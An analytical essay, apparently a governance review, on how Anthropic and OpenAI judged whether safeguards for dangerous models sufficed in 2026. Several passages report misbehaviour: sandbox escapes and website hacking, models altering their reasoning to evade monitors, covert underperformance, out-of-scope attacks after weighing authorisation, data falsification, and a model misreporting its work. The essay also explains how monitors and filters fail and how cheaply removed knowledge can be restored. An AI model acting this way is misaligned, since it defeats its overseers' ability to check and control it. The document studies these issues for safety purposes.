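In one trial, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a known biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%, plus or minus 13 points. The second score is 2.53 times the first, just under Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 times for stronger protections, but the upper end of the range is about 3 times, which exceeds it. All the participants made critical errors.

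Someone with a written plan still has much to do before they have a working weapon. Anthropic says it is hard to estimate from such scores how much real help an attacker would get over months, because attackers' skills are uncertain, experts disagree about how much practical know-how matters, and testers have to use substitutes for the dangerous tasks. The worked example needs this estimate to get its 6%, but Anthropic does not attempt it. It describes the ways an attacker might get help, including stealing the model's weights and misusing an approved customer's exemption from the filters, and explains in words why it thinks most of them are unlikely.

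By August the rating for misalignment had risen from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic said it was not slowing development broadly. No rating triggers a halt under its policy. As thezvi points out, nobody has strictly defined "very low", "low" or "medium", so an outsider could not tell which rating fits the 0.06 successes a year in the worked example.

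The parts of the August argument about misalignment also share a weakness. The argument breaks the risk down into the chance that some form of misalignment occurs, the harm that would follow, and the share of that harm the company would fail to prevent. Anthropic argues that widespread hidden misalignment is unlikely because it would probably have noticed signs of it, and that it would prevent most of the harm from several other forms because it would probably notice those too. Both arguments rely on the claim that its models are not good at hiding what they do. Anthropic acknowledges that if this claim is false, many of its others fail too. As with the two filters, multiplying several small estimates gives too low an answer if one mistake could mean that all the true values are large.

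There is some reason to doubt that Anthropic would notice. According to thezvi, models in one set of Anthropic's tests had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, which Anthropic discovered only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI.

Outside reviewers have disagreed more with Anthropic's reasoning than with its ratings. METR (2026) concluded that the February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for automated research, and criticised the rigour of the overall argument. In a separate review of sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR agreed with the "very low but not negligible" rating but found several of the supporting claims weak. METR was confident in that rating partly because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence a developer doesn't have when deciding whether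 to release a model for the first time.

For internal use of models, Delaney and colleagues propose that developers organise the argument around means, motive and opportunity. A model, or an employee with access to one, can cause serious harm only with the ability and inclination to do so and a chance to do so undetected. To argue that opportunity is lacking, a developer has to test its own controls by regularly attacking them. Delaney and colleagues expect motive to matter most as models improve, although it is hard to measure.

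They would also require each report to include the best counterarguments to its own conclusion and to put bounds on uncertainty where possible, since they consider false precision worse than admitted uncertainty. Like a single word such as "low", a range would avoid false precision, but it would also give bounds.

### How far the estimates differ

Where Anthropic's August report gave numbers, the ranges were very wide. For new biological or chemical weapons, it put the chance that any one threat actor makes an attempt at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that somebody then uses the weapon at 5% to 20% per decade. These figures, which thezvi relays, multiply to between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each actor. The report's overall estimates ran from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would fit about ten such actors.

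thezvi thinks even the high end is too low. Large states seem to him likelier to try than 1% to 10%, and the chance of use looks far too small once it includes accidents. He also argues that 1 in 50 per decade would already make this a very important risk to contain.

The highest of Anthropic's overall estimates is 400 times the lowest. If the worked example were equally uncertain, and one added success a year were the high estimate, the low estimate would be 0.0025, which is below the limit of 0.01 even without safeguards. Two competent experts could therefore disagree about whether the same model needs safeguards, even before considering how well the filters work.

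The result can also depend on how the developer combines such estimates. Suppose one expert puts the risk at 1 in 50 per decade and another at 1 in 20,000. Their ordinary average is about 1 in 100, while their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 1 in 1,000. If the developer thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, the ordinary average gives the expected risk, which the higher estimate largely determines. With a limit of 1 in 500 per decade, the developer would stop if it used the ordinary average and carry on if it used the geometric mean.

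## Check whether any other mitigation would do

When the estimated risk exceeds the limit, the developer has to consider what other mitigations it could add. It also has to know which risk is too high, because each mitigation lowers only some risks.

| Option | Risk it mainly lowers | Main cost | What would rule it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining the behaviour | Harmful answers and unauthorised actions | Training time, more refusals | Overseers cannot tell better behaviour from better concealment, or attackers have the weights |
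| Filters and monitoring | Misuse of a service, some misbehaviour by the model | Blocked legitimate requests, less privacy | Dangerous requests look just like legitimate ones, or attackers have the weights |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | Misuse, including some misuse of stolen or published weights | Loss of related useful abilities | Attackers can cheaply put the knowledge back |
| Vetted access | Misuse by the general public | Most legitimate users go without | The danger comes from the model itself, or vetting cannot keep up with demand |
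| Internal use only | Misuse by outsiders | Lost revenue and public benefit | The model is too dangerous for even the developer to run |
| Stronger security | Theft of the weights | Money, slower research | Likely attackers can beat any defence the company can build |
| Delay | Whatever risk improves in the meantime | Later benefits, a smaller lead over rivals | Nothing is likely to improve |
| Not training the model | All risk from that model | All of its benefits | The model already exists |

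If the main worry is theft, for example, neither filters nor vetting will help, because a thief can run the model without them.

### Retraining, filters and monitoring

When a model misbehaves in a test, its developer can train it further to act differently. This often changes what the model does without removing the underlying ability. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that anyone with the weights can undo existing safeguards of this kind within several hundred steps of further training.

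If the weights stay on the company's own machines, the harder problem is telling whether the retraining worked. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites insiders who say that the most advanced unreleased models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or given monitors a misleading version of it. If overseers see less bad behaviour from such a model after retraining, the model could be behaving better or concealing more.

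Filters run outside the model, so they depend less on the model behaving well, and Anthropic's tests suggest that they can slow misuse considerably with little extra computation. They suit some fields better than others. In cybersecurity, a request to find a flaw in a program may come from an attacker or from the person who maintains the program, and a filter strict enough to stop the attacker will often stop the maintainer too. Monitoring also has drawbacks, which come up again in the case of OpenAI's Astra models.

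### Removing dangerous knowledge

A developer can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by removing documents from its training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They used a list of key terms to flag documents that might contain biology relevant to weapons. The strictest version of the filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data. In a milder version, a second program checked the flagged documents for the last stage of training and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

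The researchers then gave the models a public test of biology knowledge that stands in for weapons knowledge. The filtered models did no better than chance when they could not compare the possible answers side by side, and they showed no measurable loss in unrelated subjects. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training.

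A filtered model could still answer the questions if someone gave it a passage containing the answer. Adding another safeguard helped, but no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues think filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as producing abusive text. Filtering would therefore do little for a developer worried about a model's motives.

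An attacker might restore the knowledge cheaply. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of specialised biology models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights. The filtering reduced performance on viral proteins, especially in larger models, and left performance on other proteins largely intact. But further training on the removed data restored the lost performance, and for the largest model this cost $47 to $79 in computing time. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100.

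In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the data and also periodically trained the model to do worse on some of the removed documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with about a billion weights, needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage over filtering alone grew with model size, from a factor of 3 in the smallest model to 20 in the largest.

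Even with a twentyfold improvement, 2 million tokens is only about as much text as 15 or 20 novels. Nobody has tested whether the same improvement would apply to the protein models. If it did, an attacker would need to spend about $1,600 instead of $80, which is still far less than the almost $30,000 that novice attackers could have in the hypothetical safety case by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues.

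But computing time may not be the main obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the test and the documents they used cost more than $200,000 to create, and that an attacker might struggle to assemble truly dangerous material. The low estimates are for an attacker who already has suitable data and knows how to use it. How much protection these requirements give is unclear, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists durable removal of dangerous knowledge from openly released models as a research priority.

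### Published weights

Publishing the weights is the hardest case because the developer gives up most of the mitigations in the table. Apart from the removal of knowledge from the model, the developer's best argument for release is that the model is too weak for even a capable attacker to cause serious harm with it.

OpenAI made this argument in August 2025 for gpt-oss, its two models with published weights. Before release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of over a million dollars, but unable to build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training systems to produce one version that almost never refused harmful requests, then others trained further in biology or cybersecurity.

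They compared the results with o3, an OpenAI model the company had judged below its High threshold in both fields. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. On four outside tests, the two scored about the same. In cybersecurity, the altered model scored below o3 throughout, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that the model did not reach the High level. OpenAI then published the weights.

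This is a much better test than counting how often the original model refuses, because it measures the model an attacker could have after release. Wallace and colleagues say they may still have underestimated the danger, because they had little specialist training data, gave the model fairly simple tools, and did not try putting back the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Some of that filtering may have made little difference. OpenAI had roughly halved several of the biology datasets, yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as a similar model whose developers had not done this.

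OpenAI also relied partly on marginal risk. On most of the biology tests, another model with published weights already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues caution that developers should consider absolute risk too, since small increases can add up.

The case for releasing gpt-oss depended on the model falling short of the High level, since its safeguards had failed completely in the test. That argument will not work for a model that does reach the High level, and the experiments on removing knowledge have not yet produced a replacement. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach that level and that continued safe release would probably need new approaches. A developer with such a model today would have good reason to conclude that no available mitigation makes publishing the weights safe, though it might still be able to offer the model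 as a service.

### Vetted access and Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic chose vetted access for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It had found that the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, announced that eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, would use the model for defensive security work. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

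The company gave two main reasons. Other developers would probably have similar models before long, so defenders needed a head start. The company also lacked safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it hoped to release models of the same class once it had such safeguards. It would test them first on a less dangerous model.

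Safeguards improved quickly, but Anthropic's public statements about them were hard to reconcile. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet security requirements. It said that Anthropic had not yet developed the "highly robust safeguards" that general release would need, and knew of no other developer that had. On 9 June, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, and described its new safeguards as robust enough.

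The most likely explanation is that Anthropic accepted a cruder safeguard than it had wanted. On 2 June it was looking for filters that were both strong and precise. The filters it released a week later send any request they flag to a weaker model, and they flag most requests about biology and chemistry. They take effect in fewer than 5% of sessions, sometimes on harmless requests. Business customers must also let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. The release therefore became possible partly because the company was willing to place a greater burden on users.

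Anthropic had evidence that the filters worked. Outside testers competing for rewards found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. Vetted users could use Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic has kept this arrangement. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model available only to vetted organisations, and Fable 5.2 is the same model with safeguards.

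Vetted access becomes harder to secure as it grows. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations to need the most advanced cyber abilities, and each one adds staff who might misuse the model and accounts that somebody might steal. In October it introduced three tiers of access for security professionals. Some abilities may not suit tiers. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biology tasks, suggests that developers should offer some sensitive laboratory skills by tier but block help with evading biosecurity screening for everyone.

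### Keeping a model inside the company

If vetting outsiders is not enough, a developer can refuse to give any of them access to a model. In November 2026, Mills reported for the news site Axios that people at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating this for future models. Both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believed that these could be released safely. Some people inside and outside the companies questioned whether to train new models at all.

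The article draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates, so it is good evidence that the doubts are widespread. It is weaker evidence that they are correct, because the sources are anonymous and the article gives no test results for the unreleased models. The sources disagreed about whether the models are "too powerful to ever release", as the headline puts it. Some thought the problem could be fixed, which implies that the models could be released later. Others were not convinced and wanted companies to stop training new models entirely. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases.

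Anthropic replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility starts in training. This is right about several of the most serious risks, since a model can be stolen, be misused by staff or cause damage itself without being released. According to Mills, unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking incidents, including the Hugging Face hack.

Internal use may even increase some risks, because staff often have tools with fewer restrictions than the public product. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic recommends that developers of models able to automate AI research guard against malicious insiders with the most access, including the chief executive. A developer that cannot watch its own staff and models closely enough to do this should not assume internal use is a safe fallback.

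### Protections beyond one company

A developer may be unable to keep a model at all if it can't protect the weights well enough. When Anthropic introduced version 3.0 of its policy, it argued that some of the protections in the earlier policy might be impossible without collective action. Its example was SL5, the highest level on RAND's security scale, which is meant to stop top-priority operations by the institutions most capable of cyberattack. Anthropic quoted RAND's finding that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

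The quotation about SL5 does not show that SL4, one level lower, is out of reach, and version 3.0 recommends security roughly equal to SL4 for new chemical and biological weapons and for automated AI research. Anthropic does say that the right level depends on which attackers remain outside any credible international agreement, so it could be higher than SL4.

When a company says it can't adopt a mitigation, it may mean that it lacks the means, that the cost would ruin it while its rivals spend less, or that the mitigation would achieve little because rivals pose the same danger. Only a lack of means makes the mitigation unavailable. High cost is a reason to reject an available mitigation, and the company should defend that decision openly. The argument about rivals is about whether to act alone, which people dispute on other grounds.

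Under the Seoul commitments, a company is not justified in going ahead even if it truly cannot provide the missing protection, whether that protection is technical or political. If government help would make SL5 possible, the company can accurately say that no mitigation available to it alone is good enough. The government can at least learn from this what the company needs.

### Delay, and not training the model

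Delay reduces risk only if something improves in the meantime. The delay with Mythos Preview gave defenders time to repair their software before attackers had similar tools. By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. But Anthropic said that checking, reporting and repairing the flaws had become the bottleneck, so the number found overstates how much safer the software was.

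A developer's lead over its rivals also limits what it can gain by waiting. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. If rivals catch up after six months and release such models without safeguards, delaying for a year gives defenders only about six months' head start. This limit doesn't apply to a delay for improving a company's own security, because the weights being protected stay dangerous whatever rivals do. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve its security.

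Not training the model prevents all the risks in the table, but it means giving up the activity. The developer turns to this option if it cannot find any combination of mitigations that would make training itself safe enough. It may first be able to train a smaller model or leave out dangerous data. Once the model exists, it is too late not to train it, but the developer can delete the weights or lock them away. If it keeps them, it still has to protect them.

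### Recording a verdict that can change

Whether a mitigation is available depends on the date. In April Anthropic judged existing safeguards insufficient for general release, but Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the company released a public version less than three months later. A useful record of such a judgment would state the activity and the date, and list each option the developer rejected, with the reason for rejecting it and the finding that would make the developer reconsider.

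In its April announcement, Anthropic said it had decided against general release because no safeguard could yet block the most dangerous outputs. It said new safeguards would change that decision, after a trial on another model, but not what test result would count as strong enough. Outsiders could see in June that Anthropic had changed its mind, but they could not check whether the safeguards had met a standard set in advance.

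The US government's intervention three days after the release left less of a record, so another developer could learn little from it about what it would have to fix. On 12 June the government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both for all users because it could not reliably check nationality. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, which the company believed involved a way around the safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced on 30 June that the government had lifted the controls. CyberScoop reported that the models would return with new guardrails and filters against jailbreaks, but shortly before their return Fortune (2026) had found it unclear what steps would satisfy the government.

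Companies' existing reports may also omit the most important decisions. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy required risk reports to explain how the company decided whether to continue, but only for models in public use and certain models in internal use. If Anthropic had rejected every option and shelved a model, the policy would not have required it to publish its reasons.

A decision to go ahead needs the same kind of record, including the findings that would reverse it. A developer has good reason to demand stronger evidence before publishing weights than before opening a service, because it can never undo the release of weights, whereas it could reverse a mistaken refusal to publish them the following month.

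### Ending the search too early, or never

A developer may give up before it has tried an option that would have worked. If Anthropic had decided in April that models like Mythos could never be safe for the public, its own judgment two months later would have contradicted that decision. This mistake results in lost benefits, some of which the developer can usually recover by looking again.

The opposite mistake is to keep patching a system that continues to fail. Each repair looks reasonable by itself, but people remain exposed to the risk if the model stays in use. Repeated testing also makes a false pass more likely. If each inadequate version of a safeguard has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of 14 such versions passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%.

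The developer can reduce that chance by using new testers and new questions for each version, and by deciding in advance how many failures will end the attempt. It can also suspend the risky activity while it searches. A long search then takes up the company's time and money but does not expose the public to a model that has already failed.

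## A worked case: OpenAI's Astra models in 2026

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI repeatedly had to judge whether its mitigations were good enough for its Astra models. It slowed their development in August, released GPT-6 Astra in September, cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Each decision depended on a rule, evidence and someone with the authority to decide, and OpenAI disclosed more about some of these than others.

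### The breach of Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had escaped their sandbox during testing and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). The models, which did not include Astra, had been working on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in turning known software flaws into working attacks.

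OpenAI immediately paused research in which its frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each job separately before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes the company's two-week pause in reinforcement learning to the need to harden its training systems. OpenAI also concluded from later tests that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the breach. If so, the company already had safeguards in July that would have worked, but was not using them for its tests at the time.

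Several AI safety experts told Fortune that the models appeared to have reached the framework's Critical level for cyberattack, at which OpenAI had pledged to pause development (*AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, 2026). A model can reach this level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or by carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

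One break-in is not enough to show that a model has reached the Critical level, because the target must be well defended and the strategy new. OpenAI continued to rate its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the lower High level. But the breach made it harder to rule out Critical, and less than two weeks after the experts' comments, OpenAI was using "cannot rule out" as its standard for Astra.

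### The August finding and the new monitoring

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability. The company had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. The announcement gave no scores and did not identify who had made the judgment. A White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

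OpenAI then paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. These included isolated test environments, limited network access, and encrypted weights. OpenAI also required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, and later required the model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it.

Before the breach, OpenAI had monitored the work it considered most dangerous, but not every training run or test in which a model used tools. In the new system, which OpenAI described on 18 August, detectors that need little compute first inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token. They pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before and between actions. For the most serious alarms, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the work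 unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

OpenAI estimated that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. That is a substantial amount, but the company could evidently provide it. Speed is a greater limitation. OpenAI aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so with another 30 minutes for staff to investigate, a model could keep acting for about an hour. Monitoring on this timetable can limit a long attack but may be too late to stop a quick one.

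### Whether OpenAI followed its halt clause

The framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until the company had specified safeguards and security controls for that level. OpenAI stopped some work but never stopped developing Astra altogether.

On 18 August, some Astra training and tests were continuing under the new controls, while a significant number of other jobs remained paused. OpenAI restarted the large reinforcement learning run it had paused on 28 August, and announced on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level. The company had therefore resumed the most important work the halt clause might have stopped before it formally applied the label that triggers the clause.

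Read literally, OpenAI probably did not break its rule, because the clause covers models that are Critical and in August the company knew only that Astra might be Critical. But such a rule gives little protection if it takes effect only after weeks of confirming tests, because the developer is working with the dangerous model during those weeks. If "cannot rule out" was enough to trigger the clause, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra until it had specified the safeguards. On 18 August, it said it had "defined and started implementing" its stronger security requirements.

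There is a reasonable case for stopping job by job. A training run in a well-isolated environment is less dangerous than one with internet access, and OpenAI needed to run the model to find out how capable it was and whether its safeguards worked. The company also accepted real delays. OpenAI seems to have followed the purpose of the clause for its riskiest work without carrying out the complete halt that the wording suggests.

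OpenAI published something like a standard for the Critical level. Safeguards at that level must "robustly prevent" criminals from using the model for the most serious attacks and "rapidly detect and contain" harmful actions that the model takes without authorisation. This wording is too general to show whether a particular set of safeguards is good enough.

### The evidence for releasing GPT-6 Astra

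OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the company first found that it could not rule out the Critical level. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report published with the model, is the fullest public record of any of these decisions.

The finding that Astra was Critical rested mainly on two trials supervised by OpenAI's experts, who were not allowed to give the model ideas. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating system, and built working attacks on both. The browser attack took 29 hours against a version that turned out to lack some protections, and another 12 hours against the official release.

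The outside evidence was more mixed. The security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Two successes are also a small sample for a threshold that refers to "many" systems. OpenAI could have used these results to argue for the High level, but given the uncertainty it chose stronger protection.

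OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group based its recommendation on an internal report, and the company's leaders decided that the safeguards met the framework's "sufficiently minimize" test for release. OpenAI published a summary of the report but kept the full version private, partly because it contained information that might help attackers.

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests, added filters, restricted suspicious accounts, and kept the most sensitive abilities for vetted users. In a test of legitimate security work that involved demonstrating a flaw, Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks under standard access and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted users. Four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new ones, which the company said it had addressed.

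OpenAI also extended its monitoring for misaligned actions to customers' use of the model. The monitor runs alongside the model's work instead of approving each action first, so harm can occur before it intervenes. For some API requests, the monitor cannot link separate steps or pause the conversation. It may also interrupt harmless work.

On most measures of behaviour Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it was harder to monitor.

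| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked systems outside its task during the hardest hacking exercises | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a warning or restriction at work | 64% | 19% |
| Caused a misaligned outcome in simulated office work, with the usual instructions | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Received a serious misbehaviour flag in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Refused known types of jailbreak for cyberattack | 59.0% | 91.5% |
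| Followed instructions to alter how it wrote its reasoning, at moderate length | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Human working time of maths problems it could solve half the time without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Showed signs in its reasoning of suspecting a test, in simulated coding work | 2.8% | 9.6% |

The UK AI Security Institute measured the result for maths without written reasoning. The other figures are OpenAI's.

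### Lower monitorability

The last three rows matter because OpenAI's monitors rely partly on reading a model's reasoning. A model that can alter its written reasoning could mislead the monitors, and one that can solve harder problems without writing out its reasoning gives them less to read.

In one test, OpenAI told models to purposely do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read only the models' reasoning caught nearly all such cases with GPT-5.6 Sol, but fewer than 11% with Astra. In another test, Astra wrote less reasoning when told that a monitor was reading it, even though nobody had asked it to hide anything, and the monitor caught less of its misbehaviour.

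Monitors that could also see the model's actions did much better, catching every case in that second test. In sabotage tests, a specialised monitor with a full view caught almost every case. OpenAI's production system was less reliable, and Astra sometimes avoided triggering the system's highest-priority alarm. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide long, complicated reasoning inside ordinary text, so a harmful plan that required such reasoning would probably still be visible.

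Deliberate underperformance is the harder problem. OpenAI acknowledged that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly. This affects the capability assessments as well as the monitoring, because OpenAI's conclusions that Astra was below Critical in biology and below High in AI self-improvement both relied on tests in which the model failed to reach a certain score. OpenAI had no evidence that Astra had underperformed without being told to, but the inability argument in these two fields now depended more heavily on the model's good behaviour.

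Researchers disagree on the cause. OpenAI was fairly confident that it had not directly trained the model to change its reasoning, and quite confident that changes to the model's architecture did not explain the result. The commentary *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* suggests that the problem is related to a new technique called recurrent depth, which lets a model do more internal processing before it writes anything. The cause matters for the choice of mitigation because, if the technique is responsible, OpenAI could build later models without it, though they would be somewhat less capable.

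Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparedness work on AI self-improvement, called the change "an important decrease in monitorability", according to the technology publication The Stack. The newsletter Transformer more harshly described dangerous cyber abilities in a model that researchers "can't understand or confidently control". That claim about understanding and control goes beyond what the tests showed, since monitors with a full view still caught most of the misbehaviour they were looking for, but it fairly describes what might happen if the trend continued.

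### The adverse UK results

The UK AI Security Institute tested whether Astra would attack outside software suppliers to complete difficult cybersecurity exercises. The exercises took place in a simulated environment where internet access appeared to be on by accident. Astra attacked suppliers in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they more explicitly ruled it out.

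Astra often considered whether an action was within its authorised scope and then took it anyway. It frequently asked the user for permission, but in some runs it went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

A clear instruction therefore prevented most of the attacks. This is more encouraging for a company that controls its model's instructions than for a public release, where many users will not state such limits. Astra also often suspected, correctly, that the exercise was simulated. If it attacked only for that reason, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. The institute had not settled this question when OpenAI released the model.

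Test awareness also weakens the favourable results. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one test, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra expressed awareness of being tested in about half of Apollo's samples. Apollo had only three days and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

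The UK institute also ran out of time to test how well monitors worked when Astra acted as an agent. Given what OpenAI had found, this was probably the most important missing test. OpenAI relied on evidence that Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol. If it had required proof that overseers could monitor the model, it would have had good reason to wait for the test.

Part of that evidence depends on the monitoring. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with each model. An automated monitor, which relied on the chain of thought, raised 73 serious flags for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 for Astra. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. But if the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour and only 37% of Astra's, the two models would have misbehaved equally often. Nothing in the results shows that the monitor became that much worse, and several other tests measured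 actions directly. Still, the 53% reduction in flags is weaker evidence than it would be if Astra's reasoning were as easy to read as Sol's.

On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to say more prominently that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. The qualification was right, but it would have been more useful before the company's leaders made the decision.

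### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported for the Wall Street Journal on 28 September that the company had dropped it after its researchers raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become worse than its predecessor in two areas:

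- It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done.
- It was more likely to go ahead without permission, and it sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

OpenAI confirmed the decision later that day, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

OpenAI did not explain publicly what standard GPT-6.1 had failed to meet. The standard more likely came from the company's August requirement for stronger evidence of alignment than from the framework's capability thresholds, because GPT-6.1 did not fail by being too capable. OpenAI said in August that it needed an approach that went beyond the existing framework, and in September that models with Astra's abilities must meet "a very high standard for alignment", but neither statement specified what result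 would be good enough.

It is also unclear who made the final decision, or whether OpenAI considered narrower options, such as retraining the model or offering it only for tasks that did not involve outside tools. The company said it would concentrate on making future models safer, so it was abandoning this version, not just delaying it. But this does not show that OpenAI thought no available mitigation would work, since it may have decided that its effort was better spent on the next model.

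OpenAI also gave up relatively little by cancelling the model. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, so OpenAI went without its newest model for perhaps a month or two. Zeff called the cancellation a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety. The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI will act on a bad alignment result, but weaker evidence of what it would do if stopping meant having no competitive model to sell.

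OpenAI paused training again in September. Its condition for restarting was additional safeguards, which was less specific than the isolation and monitoring requirements it had described in August.

### The release of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's November announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests. They took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

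The accompanying system card also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Both had already been problems with GPT-6 Astra.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Better than GPT-5.6 Sol on most of OpenAI's tests | Worse than its predecessor on honesty and authorised scope | About the same as GPT-6 Astra on most tests, worse on two |
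| Monitorability | Much lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's | Unclear | Lower than GPT-6 Astra's in some tests |
| Main added mitigation | Monitoring of customers' use, stronger refusals, vetted access | Unclear | Instructions to reduce omissions in Codex |
| Decision | Released in September | Cancelled in September | Released in November |

GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 both did worse than an earlier model on some form of honest reporting, but OpenAI released only GPT-6.2, most likely because its problem was smaller and easier to fix. Failing to mention a missing file is less serious than exceeding one's authority, and OpenAI had an instruction that helped. The instruction does not change the model itself, so customers who use GPT-6.2 outside Codex may not get the same benefit.

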